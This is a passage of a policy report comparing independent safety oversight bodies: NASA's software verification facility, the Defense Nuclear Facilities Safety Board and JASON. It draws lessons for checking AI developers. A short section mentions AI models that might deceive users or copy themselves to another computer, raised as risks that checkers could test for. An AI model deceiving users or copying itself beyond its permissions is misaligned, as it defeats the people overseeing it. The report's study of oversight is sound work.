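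The shuttle's clean record could not rule out a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster from each of the eight errors that flew, because even at those odds the shuttle would have had a better than 99 percent chance of avoiding disaster. The program office was treating good luck and good software as the same thing, although either could have explained the record.

This estimate assumes that nobody else would have found the 12 errors in time, but some would probably have turned up in later tests. On the other hand, the log omits errors that the developers avoided after talking to the checkers. NASA staff and the developers told the committee that this had happened, and their testimony is fairly strong because some of them wanted to get rid of the checkers.

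### Four degrees of independence

NASA's three-part test of independence for the Fairmont facility closely follows the one in the 1993 report. The National Research Council also said that checkers should have their own analysis tools, or separately test any they share with the developer, because a faulty tool can hide the same error from both. It said they should give their findings to the developers and the program's managers at the same time, so that nobody can soften a finding before it reaches the managers.

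The report describes four common arrangements:

| Form | Who the checkers are | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | An outside team that reports to a part of the customer not involved in development | Findings may reach the developers late |
| Modified | A separate company under the same program managers as the developers | The program controls the budget and the scope |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, under different managers | They share the company's culture and its commercial pressures |
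| Embedded | The developer's own staff, under the same managers | They may go along with a bad group decision |

Most safety teams at AI companies would fall in the last two rows. A rival developer would be as independent as the first row describes, but would have no right to see the code.

Distance between checkers and developers can have a drawback. The Air Force told the committee that the farther its checkers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to arrive. It also thought that just having a capable checking team made developers more careful. Scott Sagan worried about the opposite effect, that people relax when somebody else is checking, but both effects may be real.

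The shuttle had the modified form. Intermetrics had good technical independence but little control over its budget or its choice of work. That technical independence was flawed, because Intermetrics also supplied the compiler, the program that translated the shuttle's source code into instructions for the onboard computers. Intermetrics did report errors in its own compiler, but it had an obvious reason not to look for them.

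### The error on Endeavour

In May 1992, Endeavour's crew nearly had to abandon a stranded communications satellite because the software that calculated rendezvous maneuvers could not reach an answer. The software stored the shuttle's position and velocity at high numerical precision but the limits for the calculation at a lower precision. Engineers on the ground rescued the mission by sending up a suitable value.

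After an earlier report of a precision problem, the control board had already asked Intermetrics and the developers to look for errors like this one. Intermetrics built a tool that found more than 3,400 places in the primary software where the precisions did not match. To save money, the program then limited the detailed analysis to functions it considered critical to safety, which did not include the rendezvous calculation. The National Research Council thought Intermetrics "may well have discovered" the error if it had been free to continue.

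The checkers had access to the faulty code, the skill to find the error and a tool that searched for that kind of mistake, but they did not control the scope of their review. An AI company could limit an outside evaluator in the same way by hiring it to examine only the dangers the company already takes seriously.

Endeavour's problem also shows why verification is not enough, because the requirements themselves had specified the mismatched precisions. An IBM engineer said afterward, correctly, that the software "had been properly coded" and had therefore passed all its preflight tests. The organizations involved blamed one another.

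The Council recommended removing the checkers from the control of the shuttle program and the NASA centers that developed its software. An earlier Council committee had recommended the same thing in 1988. NASA founded the Fairmont program in 1993.

### What the facility counts

SpaceNews reported in 2006 that the facility's engineers had caught 248 flaws in six years that could have ended a mission and possibly killed people. That is about 41 a year. The facility was reviewing software for 25 missions that year, so a typical mission may have had one or two such flaws a year. Its budget was $37.6 million, so each flaw cost roughly $900,000 to find, a little less than on the shuttle.

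The number came from Bill Jackson, then the facility's acting director, and there are good reasons to discount it. The facility decided which flaws to count. Flaws that "could have" ended a mission may range from those likely to do so to those with only a remote chance. The count also does not distinguish flaws the developers would have found a month later from flaws that would have remained in the software during flight. In one example, the checkers found a fault in software meant to restart a shuttle after a power failure. According to the facility's documents, the fault could have disabled the shuttle's thermal protection, but the staff could not say which mission was involved.

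Newer figures measure other things. NASA reported that in fiscal 2022 the program closed 26 high-priority risks affecting 15 projects. Some of these risks were internal to the program, so the number doesn't show whether the checkers were finding more or fewer errors than in 2006. NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* (2026) reports that Fletcher Newell, an engineer with less than a year on the job, found more than 70 issues "with clear mission impact" in Gateway, a planned station near the Moon, and later in a nuclear-powered spacecraft called SR-1 Freedom. The count comes from NASA's own profile of him, but it suggests that developers still miss many problems that a second reader can find.

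The 1992 evidence is the oldest but still the most convincing, because an outside committee examined it and a program office that wanted to cancel the work accepted that it had been effective. A test with planted faults would be better still, since it would show how many the developers and the Fairmont engineers each found.

### Projects the facility never saw

The facility can only find errors in software that it is sent. In 2003, NASA's Office of Inspector General found that the agency had never given the facility a complete list of its software projects. The facility was supposed to tell project managers when they needed to assess their software for independent checking, but it did not know about every project. NASA agreed to fix this.

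NASA OIG reported that in 2014 the agency's chief engineer selected 17 projects as having the greatest likelihood and worst consequences of failure, but the program could afford to check only 13. The other four, which included three Earth-observing missions, had to accept the risk or find some other way to reduce it.

NASA was also overpaying for the facility's building. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who chaired the committee that controls federal spending, had helped bring the facility to his state. West Virginia University's research corporation built it with a $10 million NASA grant and was supposed to cover the running costs, but NASA paid more than $82 million toward those costs over 20 years. The inspector general estimated that NASA could save up to $9.7 million over four years, perhaps by moving the staff elsewhere, and spend the money on checking software.

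NASA stayed, and in 2019 it awarded the same landlord a contract worth up to $24.9 million over five years, according to Martin's *NASA Taps WVU Research Corp for Katherine Johnson Facility Maintenance* (2019). The arrangement may have helped the facility survive, though it looks wasteful. Program managers had tried to get rid of the shuttle's checkers within four years of their arrival, and a powerful senator can help resist that sort of pressure.

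### Who pays

Until 2003, projects paid for their own reviews, which often made the facility unpopular with their managers. The facility then got its own budget. "People like us now," Jackson told SpaceNews. Managers could no longer save money by checking less, as the program had done when it cut short the search that might have found Endeavour's error. Managers whose projects were not on the list could still pay for a review.

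The facility reports to Goddard Space Flight Center, which runs many of NASA's science missions. NASA's leaders can also change the facility's management quickly. NASA Watch, a website that follows the agency, reported one December that NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, had arrived unexpectedly and removed the facility's director, Butch Caffall, that day. The removal may have had nothing to do with the facility's findings, but a director who can be removed that quickly has a reason to avoid offending NASA's leaders.

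A separate budget protects the Fairmont program's reviewers from project managers, but not from the people who write NASA's budget. In May 2025, the White House proposed a much smaller budget for NASA. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) shows funding for engineering, safety and operations falling from $1,088 million in 2024 to $620 million. The agency planned to "significantly reduce and restructure" the Fairmont program and a sister engineering center. According to one reader's notes on the supplement, the safety office's contribution to the program would fall from $39.2 million to $9.9 million.

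In January 2026, Congress rejected almost all of the proposed cuts to NASA. The broader account that pays for safety and mission services got $3.0 billion, close to the previous year's amount, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). But House Science Committee Democrats (2026) say NASA had begun acting on the proposals before Congress voted, causing some permanent damage. GAO reported that the agency lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22 percent of the total. The White House has since proposed cutting the safety and mission services account by a third in 2027, according to The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*.

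The facility hired 51 people as civil servants in August. Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator, wants the agency's own employees to do more of its essential technical work, and Goddard started with the Fairmont facility, according to a memo in NASA Watch's *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V* (2026). At least some of the 51, including Newell, already worked there as contractors, so the number of checkers may have grown by much less.

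In 2006 contractors made up more than four-fifths of the facility's staff. Civil servants are harder to remove than contractors, which should make it easier for them to report bad news. But they also depend on NASA for their whole careers, so they may come to see its problems the way NASA does.

### Checking an AI model this way

The facility's method works best when a document defines the right answer. No such document exists for most of what an AI model does. Developers train the model instead of writing its behavior line by line, and they only partly understand the result. Intermetrics could list 3,400 mismatched precisions because each was a line of code with a known meaning, but nobody can yet search a frontier model's weights for every place where it might deceive a user.

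Much of what surrounds a model is ordinary software, though. The training code, monitoring tools, shutdown controls and permissions that limit what a model can reach all have requirements that a team could check. Different groups often write these parts, so the boundaries between the parts would be a good place to start, as they were on the shuttle.

Some AI systems also have narrow tasks with measurable answers. As an intern at Fairmont, Newell worked on a team that assessed the safety of a vision-based system for guiding spacecraft to a landing. A tester can compare the position such a system reports with the true one. For a general-purpose model, developers could write a few firm rules, such as that the model must never copy itself to another computer, and checkers could test those. The tests would measure how often the model broke a rule in the situations the checkers had thought of.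 They could not show that it would never break one, and the rules might leave out a serious danger, as the Polar Lander's requirements did.

An AI oversight board that could not evaluate the model directly might settle for confirming that the developer had followed its own safety procedures. The Johnson safety office offered to do roughly the same for the shuttle in 1992. This check would fall short in both cases because a developer can follow every procedure and still build something dangerous.

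## What a legal right to an answer gave the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress requires the Department of Energy to answer each formal recommendation from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and plan how to carry out the ones it accepts. According to GAO, Congress included provisions like these so that the department could not easily disregard the Board's advice. By contrast, NASA does not have to reply to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, and a project manager can answer the Fairmont facility by explaining why the project will accept a risk.

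The Department of Energy had put weapons production ahead of safety during the Cold War. After the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, Congress doubted that the department could keep its plants safe without outside oversight.

### How a finding becomes a plan

The Board's five members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, lead about 110 staff, roughly two-thirds of whom work in technical offices. The Board oversees about 100 facilities at 10 sites. Resident inspectors at five of the sites write weekly reports, and engineers write monthly reports on the other five.

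The law lets the Board decide what it needs to see, and the Secretary of Energy may refuse only on grounds of security clearance or need to know, as DNFSB (2026) argued in an April letter to the Secretary. The U.S. Code also requires the Board to review the design of each new facility before construction begins.

The staff try to settle problems informally first. If that fails, the Board can send a letter, which may require the department to report back. It sent 20 letters about safety issues in fiscal 2024, and half of them required a report. For the most serious problems, the Board makes a formal recommendation:

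1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft at least 30 days before the final version.
2. The Board publishes the recommendation, and the Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject all or part of it.
3. The department has 90 days to write an implementation plan for whatever the Secretary has accepted.
4. The department has a year to carry out the plan. If it needs longer, it must tell Congress why and when it will finish.

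The Board is supposed to weigh the technical and economic feasibility of what it recommends, according to DNFSB's *About Board Recommendations*.

The Department of Energy owns the weapons plants and also regulates their safety. The Board cannot order the department to do anything, fine it or license its plants. If the department rejects a recommendation or never finishes a plan, the Board can complain to Congress and the public.

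### Accepting a recommendation and carrying it out

For many years the department apparently accepted every recommendation from the Board. According to an undated profile of the Board on AllGov, a website about federal agencies, the department had never formally rejected one.

That record was less impressive than it sounds. In 2012 the Board recommended that the department decontaminate a building at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. A fire there could have exposed more than 1,000 workers to thousands of times the recommended annual limit of radiation. Six years later, the department had still not solved the problem to the Board's satisfaction, according to ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018).

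The Board has made four formal recommendations since the start of 2019, the latest in January 2024. The department accepted three of them, at least in part, and rejected one.

| Recommendation | Subject | Secretary's answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-1 | Accidents that the Pantex weapons plant in Texas had not controlled for | Accepted | The Board closed it in January 2025, after a review of whether the department's plan had worked |
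| 2019-2 | Safety of the Savannah River tritium plant | Rejected | The Board asked for yearly reports on upgrades; the department missed the one due in April 2026 |
| 2020-1 | Nuclear safety requirements across the department | Accepted | The department met 11 of 17 milestones by October 2024, but the main one is overdue |
| 2023-1 | Moving radioactive material around Los Alamos National Laboratory | Accepted | The department wrote a plan in October 2024; one of its reports arrived five months late |

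The Board sometimes keeps pursuing an issue after the Secretary rejects its recommendation. After the Secretary turned down Recommendation 2019-2, the Board sent a letter in 2023 requiring yearly reports on upgrades meant to protect workers at the tritium plant from accidents such as a fire started by an earthquake. The Secretary's formal answer is therefore not a reliable way to tell what happens at the plants.

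### Recommendation 2020-1

The Department of Energy began well on Recommendation 2020-1, which called for stronger nuclear safety requirements. In its annual report to Congress, the department says it completed 11 milestones before fiscal 2025, including everything it had promised on aging infrastructure (Department of Energy, 2026).

The remaining six mostly concerned the rules themselves. The most important was the overdue safety order, meant to clarify ambiguous requirements for the documents that govern how a nuclear facility operates. Experts from industry, the department and the Board had helped draft it. The department postponed the order from December 2024 to March 2025, according to a list of overdue work that the Board sent the Secretary in October (DNFSB, 2025). In May 2025 the department said it first needed to understand other changes under way. It gave the same reason for delaying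 two technical standards, one on classifying a facility's hazards and the other on approving its safety documents.

Another of the six is a technical paper on the options for regulation. It is due one year after the department issues the order, so it has no due date until the order exists.

Meanwhile the department was revising many of its other safety rules without showing the Board the drafts. It stopped using the system through which the Board and the department's own safety experts had commented on drafts. The Board asked for a list of regulations the department might allow to expire and set a deadline of December 18, 2025. The department never sent the list, and in May 2026 it issued a rule adding expiry dates to several regulations. The Board has also failed to obtain the Secretary's memorandum whose title refers to eliminating the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as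 reasonably achievable".

A new administration may believe the old rules were too strict, and the law allows a Secretary to reject the Board's advice and publish the reasons. But the department has not withdrawn its acceptance of Recommendation 2020-1, and as of January 2026 it had not proposed changes to its plan.

### The plutonium facility at Los Alamos

Los Alamos makes plutonium cores for nuclear weapons in a building called PF-4, and Congress wants it to produce 30 a year by 2030. In October 2025 the Board published a review of the building's safety analysis. The Board concluded that the department was putting new production capability ahead of safety upgrades, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). The delayed upgrades included better glove boxes (the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium) and systems to prevent fires after an earthquake.

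The two sides also disagree about engineering. The Board has long favored active confinement systems to keep radioactive material inside a building after an accident, while the department prefers passive ones, which may let some unfiltered air escape. The Board found that the building's safety case relied partly on assumptions that nobody could verify technically.

In June 2026 a glove box caught fire at PF-4. The Board called it the fourth preventable glove box fire there since 2023 (Horwath, 2026, *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*). Most of the building's glove boxes lacked the automatic fire suppression that the rules require.

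The Board had found an important weakness, although its October review focused more on earthquakes than on everyday fires. It asked the department for a yearly briefing on the upgrades, starting in October 2026. But the briefings don't ensure that fire suppression systems are installed, and the Board can't stop work in a glove box that lacks one.

The Board also lacks information it wants about the department's plans for producing cores. In August 2025 the acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set up a team to improve production, whose tasks included looking at reducing safety requirements. The Board asked for the team's draft plan by October and was still waiting in July 2026. The department had also finished a special study of core production but had not given it to the Board.

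### Hanford's redesign

The Board's influence was greater at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state, where the department is building a plant to treat radioactive waste. *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction* recounts that whistleblowers had called the design of one of the plant's facilities unsafe. The Board's technical staff confirmed their warnings, and the Board's intervention in 2010 and 2011 led to design changes.

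Whistleblowers raised the original warning, and the Board gave it technical backing that Congress could trust. The Board's findings prompted congressional hearings, and the Justice Department accused the contractors of using defective equipment and of lobbying illegally to weaken federal oversight. The contractors denied this but paid $125 million to settle in 2016.

The Board kept checking the plant as parts of it neared operation. In 2025 it found that the low-activity waste facility needed better technical procedures, better handovers between shifts and tighter control of departures from the approved setup. The department says it evaluated and addressed the staff's observations "appropriately". Later that year, Washington's environmental regulator gave the department the permission it needed to start treating radioactive waste there. The Board has no power to grant or withhold such permission.

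### The first fight over access

For about two decades, the department's staff had a manual for working with the Board, the first version of which the two agencies developed together in 1996. In May 2018 the department replaced it with its own Order 140.1, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020). The deputy secretary testified that the manual had blurred the line between the department, which owns and regulates the plants, and its outside advisers.

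The Board said the order improperly limited its access and put workers on the sites outside its oversight. At a hearing that August, its staff testified that they had struggled to get information since the order, including about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and safety problems at the plutonium facility, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Department officials denied changing their approach to safety and refused to suspend the order.

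Congress sided with the Board in December 2019. It changed "ready access" in the law to "prompt and unfettered access" and extended this to every defense nuclear facility, regardless of the hazard category the Secretary assigns, according to notes in the U.S. Code. It also limited the Secretary's grounds for denying access. The department issued a revised order the following June. In October 2020, GAO found that the 2018 order had conflicted even with the older, weaker law.

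GAO warned that the department might still take too broad a view of its remaining power to refuse requests, and recommended a written agreement, which the agencies signed in February 2022. ExchangeMonitor reported that the department refused no requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, and DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the department refused none in the first half of 2025.

The new law probably helped, but a new administration also took office in January 2021, so it is hard to know how much the law contributed. Congress also took 19 months to respond to Order 140.1, which would be far too long if an AI developer were withholding information about a model in training.

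The next dispute began in the second half of 2025, when the department left several of the Board's requests unanswered without formally refusing any. One was a request to discuss fire protection at the underground weapons laboratory in Nevada, where NNSA leaders approved an exemption while the Board's staff waited for a reply.

### The memorandum of March 2026

On March 10, 2026, two senior department officials sent a memorandum with new instructions to the managers of the department's sites. They stressed that the Board is an adviser with no enforcement power, and that the department must keep all authority over its own plants. Some site offices had complained that the Board's staff were asking for more than the law allowed. The officials told department staff who thought a request might be outside the Board's authority to refer it to headquarters instead of providing the information.

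The Board's April letter disputed the memorandum's reading of the law.

| Subject | The department's position | The Board's position |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the Board may see | The department may refuse requests that it judges to be outside the Board's authority | The law grants access to whatever "the Board considers necessary" |
| Draft rules and internal deliberations | The Board may review only rules now in force | The 2019 law forbids the Board to publish deliberative information, so it must be entitled to receive it |
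| Nuclear weapons | The law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the Board's work | The next sentence of the law gives the Board any weapons information it needs to oversee the plants |

The Board has the stronger argument on drafts and weapons information. Congress changed the law after the department took the same position on drafts in 2018, and the memorandum leaves out the sentence about weapons information. The department's argument about buildings is stronger, because the law limits the Board to defense nuclear facilities and the sites contain many other buildings. But when the department removes information about those buildings from a report, the Board has to trust that it removed nothing else.

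The instructions also weakened the earlier settlement by requiring staff to follow the memorandum wherever it conflicted with existing orders, until the department could rewrite those orders. The Board's lawyer asked on March 18 for a meeting with the department's lawyers and had received no reply by the end of April.

### What the Board could no longer see

In July 2026 the Board told Congress that its access problems were the most significant in its history. Besides the department's eight explicit refusals, the Board listed 17 other requests and promised reports so late that it considered them refused in practice.

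Some of the refusals look minor. NNSA barred the Board's staff from infrastructure planning meetings they had attended for a decade, saying the discussions were preliminary and largely about non-nuclear buildings. The Board can probably do its job without attending every such meeting.

The refusals at Pantex, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons, are harder to defend. NNSA permanently exempted two projects there from basic nuclear safety requirements. The Board asked for the technical reviews by NNSA's experts that supported these decisions, and NNSA refused, saying the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

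The Board also wanted to examine the electrical testers that Pantex uses on nuclear explosives, because a faulty tester could send stray current into a weapon. Its staff asked for 33 documents. NNSA cooperated in January and February, but on March 11, the day after the memorandum's date, it paused its cooperation while it considered whether the subject was within the Board's authority. In July the Board reported that it had been unable to do the review.

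The department did not respond to the Board's April letter by the May deadline. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026) reports that the department had no immediate comment on the July report. The department had earlier told Congress that it gave the Board more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests in fiscal 2025. Those figures suggest a good deal of cooperation, but only through September 2025, just before the number of unanswered requests began to grow.

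The dispute was still going on in late November. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) describes the Board's difficulty getting unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work and databases from the Nevada site.

The public also lost access to information in July, when the Board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports and other technical documents while it worked with the department to review them for sensitive material, ExchangeMonitor reported. At least some of this information later became public. In October, ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two 'near misses' in August, DNFSB says* (2026) described a September staff report on an underground waste site in New Mexico.

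### Five seats and one member

For most of its history, the Board had the three members it needs for a quorum. It fell short for a time under President Biden, and again on January 31, 2025, after its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, left when his second term ended that October. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reports that this left Patricia Lee as the only member.

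Congress contributed to the problem by barring most members from serving after their terms ended, in the same 2019 law that strengthened the Board's access. The law exempted members whom the Board needed to keep its quorum, but the exemption presumably did not help Summers because the Board had already lost its quorum.

The law also requires the President, within 180 days of the end of a member's term, to either nominate a replacement or explain the delay and submit a plan to the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to the Department of Energy's *DNFSB legislation*. For Summers's seat, that period ended in April 2026. The White House had said in 2025 that it was interviewing candidates, and the Board had sent it a list of names. By July 2026, President Trump had announced no plans to nominate anyone, though the White House had asked Congress to raise the Board's budget to $45 million.

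Much of the Board's work continues without a quorum. Inspectors still visit the plants, and Summers delegated some of his powers before he left, so senior staff can require the department to report on a problem. But the Board can no longer make the formal recommendations that the Secretary must accept or reject. It was due to lose that power by January 2026, after a year without a quorum.

The vacancies have also weakened powers that do not depend on a quorum. In April, the Board told the Secretary that some career officials had blamed its lack of a quorum for the department's failure to answer certain requests. The Board replied that the department must cooperate regardless of how many members the Board has. The Board is probably right, but with one member it has less political weight to insist on cooperation.

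Lee was still the only member in August, according to SRS Watch's *DOE's Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026), which quotes The Seattle Times. Her term ends in October 2027. Unless the Senate confirms someone else by then, the Board could have no members.

### Trouble inside the Board

The Board also had problems that the department did not cause. In 2017 its chairman, Sean Sullivan, reportedly proposed to the White House that the government abolish or shrink the Board. The Board survived, as it has survived other attempts to eliminate it. The limit on how many members could belong to one party and the need for Senate approval had not kept out a chairman who thought the country could manage without the Board.

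The following year, two outside reviews found that Board members were badly divided. Communication was poor, staff morale was low, and people who dealt with the Board wondered whether it could do its job. Reviewers eventually made 41 recommendations for improving how the Board managed itself. By September 2025 it had fully addressed 36 of them. One of the other five was to refresh its membership, which only the President and the Senate can do.

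One remedy in the 2019 law created a new conflict. The law required the Board to appoint an executive director to run its daily operations. An inspector general found that Connery, then the chair, had repeatedly "undermined" the first person to hold the job, according to Barber (2024), *DNFSB chair, members ‘undermined’ first exec director for safety watchdog*.

The Board's internal troubles make it easier for officials to argue that it is asking for too much, though they do not excuse the department for withholding documents. The troubles probably also took up time that the Board's staff could have spent on the plants.

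### The department's case against more oversight

The department's main complaint is cost and delay. Allison Bawden, a GAO director, told Malone that the Board's recommendations can slow work, disrupt budgets and schedules, and cost contractors bonuses. The Board's budget is tiny compared with that of the nuclear modernization program, which averages about $50 billion a year, but upgrades to old buildings, and the production lost while workers install them, can cost much more than the Board does.

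Bawden said a Secretary may reasonably reject a recommendation because of its cost. The law provides for this and leaves the decision with an official who must answer for both safety and production. She did not think cost justified reducing the Board's oversight. A Secretary who refuses to fund an upgrade still needs to know how dangerous the plant is without it.

The department also argues that the Board duplicates its own work, because local managers, headquarters offices and a separate assessment office already check the plants. It says the Board takes up the same engineers' time by requesting documents and attending meetings. The department doesn't want the Board's inspectors telling workers what to do during an operation, since workers could be confused about who is in charge.

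This argument would be stronger if the internal checkers could make leaders act on their findings. They all ultimately report to the Secretary, who is also responsible for production targets. At the underground laboratory in Nevada, NNSA's own analysts had already found the exemption unjustified, so an outside body was useful mainly because it could tell Congress that the leaders had overruled the analysts.

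It is still unclear whether the Board's decline has made the plants more dangerous. Bawden said in October 2025 that GAO had seen no evidence of safety getting worse since the Board lost its quorum, but she thought it might if the Board could no longer make recommendations. Since then there have been fires at Los Alamos and, in October 2026, at Savannah River National Laboratory. SRS Watch, which campaigns on safety at the Savannah River Site, says the Savannah River fire released radioactive material and that the Board had warned of problems with fire suppression there. But the run of glove box fires at Los Alamos began in 2023, before the Board lost its quorum in 2025, so the recent fires are weak evidence that the Board's empty seats have reduced safety.

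## How JASON kept its independence and lost its sponsors

JASON's members elect new members themselves, so nobody in government can weaken it by leaving seats empty, as a President can with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. But JASON depends on agencies to pay for its work, and two of its sponsors have stopped funding it.

### Professors with a summer job

In 2002 JASON had about 50 members, all tenured professors at major research universities, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). By May 2026 it had about 70, according to *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a notice in HigherGov's database of government contracts. JASON's customers include the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and civilian offices such as the Census Bureau. Roy Schwitters, a physicist who later led the group, told Physics Today that members spend weeks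 together on a problem, unlike a review committee.

Mecklin (2019), in *Why did Defense end its contract with the legendary Jason group?*, quotes a book review on why scientists joined JASON. Some wanted to serve their country or make nuclear war less likely. Others liked hard puzzles, access to secrets, or the pay, which was then $850 a day. Six weeks' work would earn about $25,000, which was useful extra income for a tenured professor but not enough to live on. Members took pride in "lemon detection", or finding the flaws in other people's ideas. The physicist Sidney Drell used the name "dunce pack" for one lemon, the "dense pack" plan to put nuclear missile silos close together.

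The nonprofit MITRE Corporation manages JASON under a single Pentagon contract. Any agency that wants a study places an order under that contract, according to an official cited in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019). This is convenient for the agencies, but one Pentagon office can endanger the whole group by not renewing the contract.

JASON elects its own members, which protects it from a sponsor that would like to add political allies. Members can also write more candidly, since a sponsor can't remove them for writing something unwelcome. The government still has some influence over who joins, because members need security clearances.

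JASON has much less control over its reports, because the agency that orders a study owns the result. The Department of Agriculture refused to release an unclassified 2016 report on ways to evaluate crop production, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations. The NNSA cited the exemption for such deliberations when it redacted the summary of JASON's plutonium study. It had published the summaries of two earlier JASON studies of plutonium, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026).

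### The 1995 study of nuclear testing

In 1995 President Clinton had to decide how strict a nuclear test ban to negotiate. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, examined how well scientists understood the performance of each type of weapon the US planned to keep, and whether more underground tests, at various limits on the size of the explosion, would add much to that understanding. The study showed that the US could keep an effective arsenal under a test ban, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*.

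JASON dated its summary August 3, and on August 11 Clinton announced that the US would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. Mecklin writes that Clinton signed the treaty in 1996 partly because of JASON's conclusion, though the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Eight days is little time for a report to change a President's mind, so Clinton was probably already leaning toward a ban and needed people with access to weapons secrets to confirm that the arsenal would still work.

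One opponent, a senator, alleged roughly that in a Senate speech that year, calling the study "a political report, not a technical report" and saying its conclusions were largely settled in advance. The senator also argued that the text supported some experiments that the other side wanted to prohibit, which would be odd if the report had been written to please that side.

The Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the weapons program, argued instead in *Stockpile Stewardship* that JASON was not independent when it reviewed the Energy Department's plans for maintaining weapons without tests, because many JASON members, including Drell, had close ties to the department. The concern is fair, because the people best able to judge a nuclear weapon have usually worked with those who build them.

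### How long plutonium cores last

Radioactive decay slowly damages a nuclear weapon's plutonium core, called a pit. If pits lasted only a few decades, the US would need a factory to replace them. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, says it persuaded Senator Jeff Bingaman to propose an outside review, which Congress required in its defense act for fiscal 2004. The NNSA hired JASON and gave it six questions, most of them about whether Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design the weapons and review each other's work, were studying aging properly.

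Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), in *Pit Lifetime*, explain how the laboratories estimated a lifetime. The first stage of a weapon must release enough energy to set off the second. The margin, M, is how far it exceeds that requirement, and U is the total uncertainty. The government can certify the weapon only while M is greater than U, so the pit's life ends when aging has made the two equal. In the simplest case, the margin shrinks by a known amount S each year and the uncertainty stays the same. The lifetime T is then:

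T = (M₀ − U₀) / S

Here M₀ and U₀ are the values when the pit is new. In a hypothetical weapon with a margin of 3, an uncertainty of 1 and a loss of 0.02 a year, the pit would last 100 years, or 95 if the true uncertainty were 1.1. With a margin of only 1.2, it would last 10 years, and the same error would cut that to five. JASON therefore advised that for weapons with thin margins, the main task was to manage the margins and uncertainties they had when new. Engineers can widen a margin without replacing the pit, for example by changing the gas that boosts the explosion.

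JASON reviewed the laboratories' tests, experiments and simulations and judged that most types of weapon had a credible minimum lifetime of more than 100 years, and that the rest had clear remedies. The laboratories' public estimate was at least 85 years for most pits, 25 to 40 years longer than scientists had previously thought.

The study weakened the case for making new pits. According to a 2007 American Physical Society newsletter, it cast doubt on the need for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a proposed new weapon. Congress declined to fund the warhead for the following year. Los Alamos made 31 pits for a different warhead between 2007 and 2011, but the NNSA did not adopt its present plan for large-scale production until 2018. JASON probably contributed to that delay, but cost and opposition to a new warhead would have mattered too.

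The NNSA was slower to act on JASON's less comforting advice. In 2006 JASON asked for more experiments on aged plutonium, including samples artificially aged by the equivalent of a century or more. In 2019 it reported that the laboratories had made progress on some of this work but had not given aging research enough priority. The NNSA accepted the criticism and started a ten-year research plan in 2021. It had another reason to act by then, because scientists had begun to observe some effects of aging.

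### Advice put to other uses

JASON's most famous study was probably its plan for a sensor barrier in the Vietnam War, Finkbeiner told NPR in WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*. American forces had trouble finding the troops and supplies that North Vietnam was sending south under thick jungle, so JASON proposed dropping sensors from aircraft to detect them. The scientists hoped the barrier would replace the bombing of North Vietnam, but the bombing continued, and the Air Force used the sensors to find more targets in Laos.

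The sensors did not work perfectly, but they led to the electronic systems that armies use now. The members faced hostility over the military's choices as well as their own. Opponents of the war called the physicist Richard Garwin a "baby killer", and someone burned down the garage of another member, Gordon MacDonald.

The 2019 letter on plutonium is a less obvious example. Senators had asked for a full new assessment of plutonium aging, but JASON could not finish one in a summer, so it agreed with the NNSA and Senate staff to write a short letter first. NNSA (2020) sent Congress the letter. One question put to JASON was what else would be prudent in addition to "re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability", a wording that assumed production was needed.

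JASON saw no impending problem with the weapons but still urged the government to restart pit production "as expeditiously as possible", because new facilities would take a long time to build and the stockpile would eventually contain some 80-year-old pits. The NNSA already had its production plan, and Liang notes that the letter became part of the justification for it. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026), Los Alamos director Thom Mason argued in 2021 that nobody could prove the old pits would fail or that they would work, so the laboratory should make new ones immediately. For a decade, the government had given too little priority to the research that might have settled the question.

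The full study followed in 2026. JASON found that plutonium is aging slowly, and recommended setting up production capabilities "that may be needed to provide options" if aging causes trouble later. Fretwell (2026), in *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans*, reports that campaigners say the study destroys the case for new factories, while the NNSA disagrees. The advice partly supports both sides, because JASON favors having a way to make pits as insurance, but its summary gives no sign that aging makes new pits urgent.

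### The fight over three members

In early 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new military technology, told JASON to admit three particular people. According to Finkbeiner, JASON replied that it chose its own members and that the three did not meet its standards. DARPA then ended its sponsorship.

JASON received $1.5 million a year from the Defense Department and $2.25 million from the Energy Department and other agencies, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Essentially Annihilated*. The other agencies' money also passed through DARPA's contract, so DARPA could stop JASON's work for agencies that had no quarrel with JASON.

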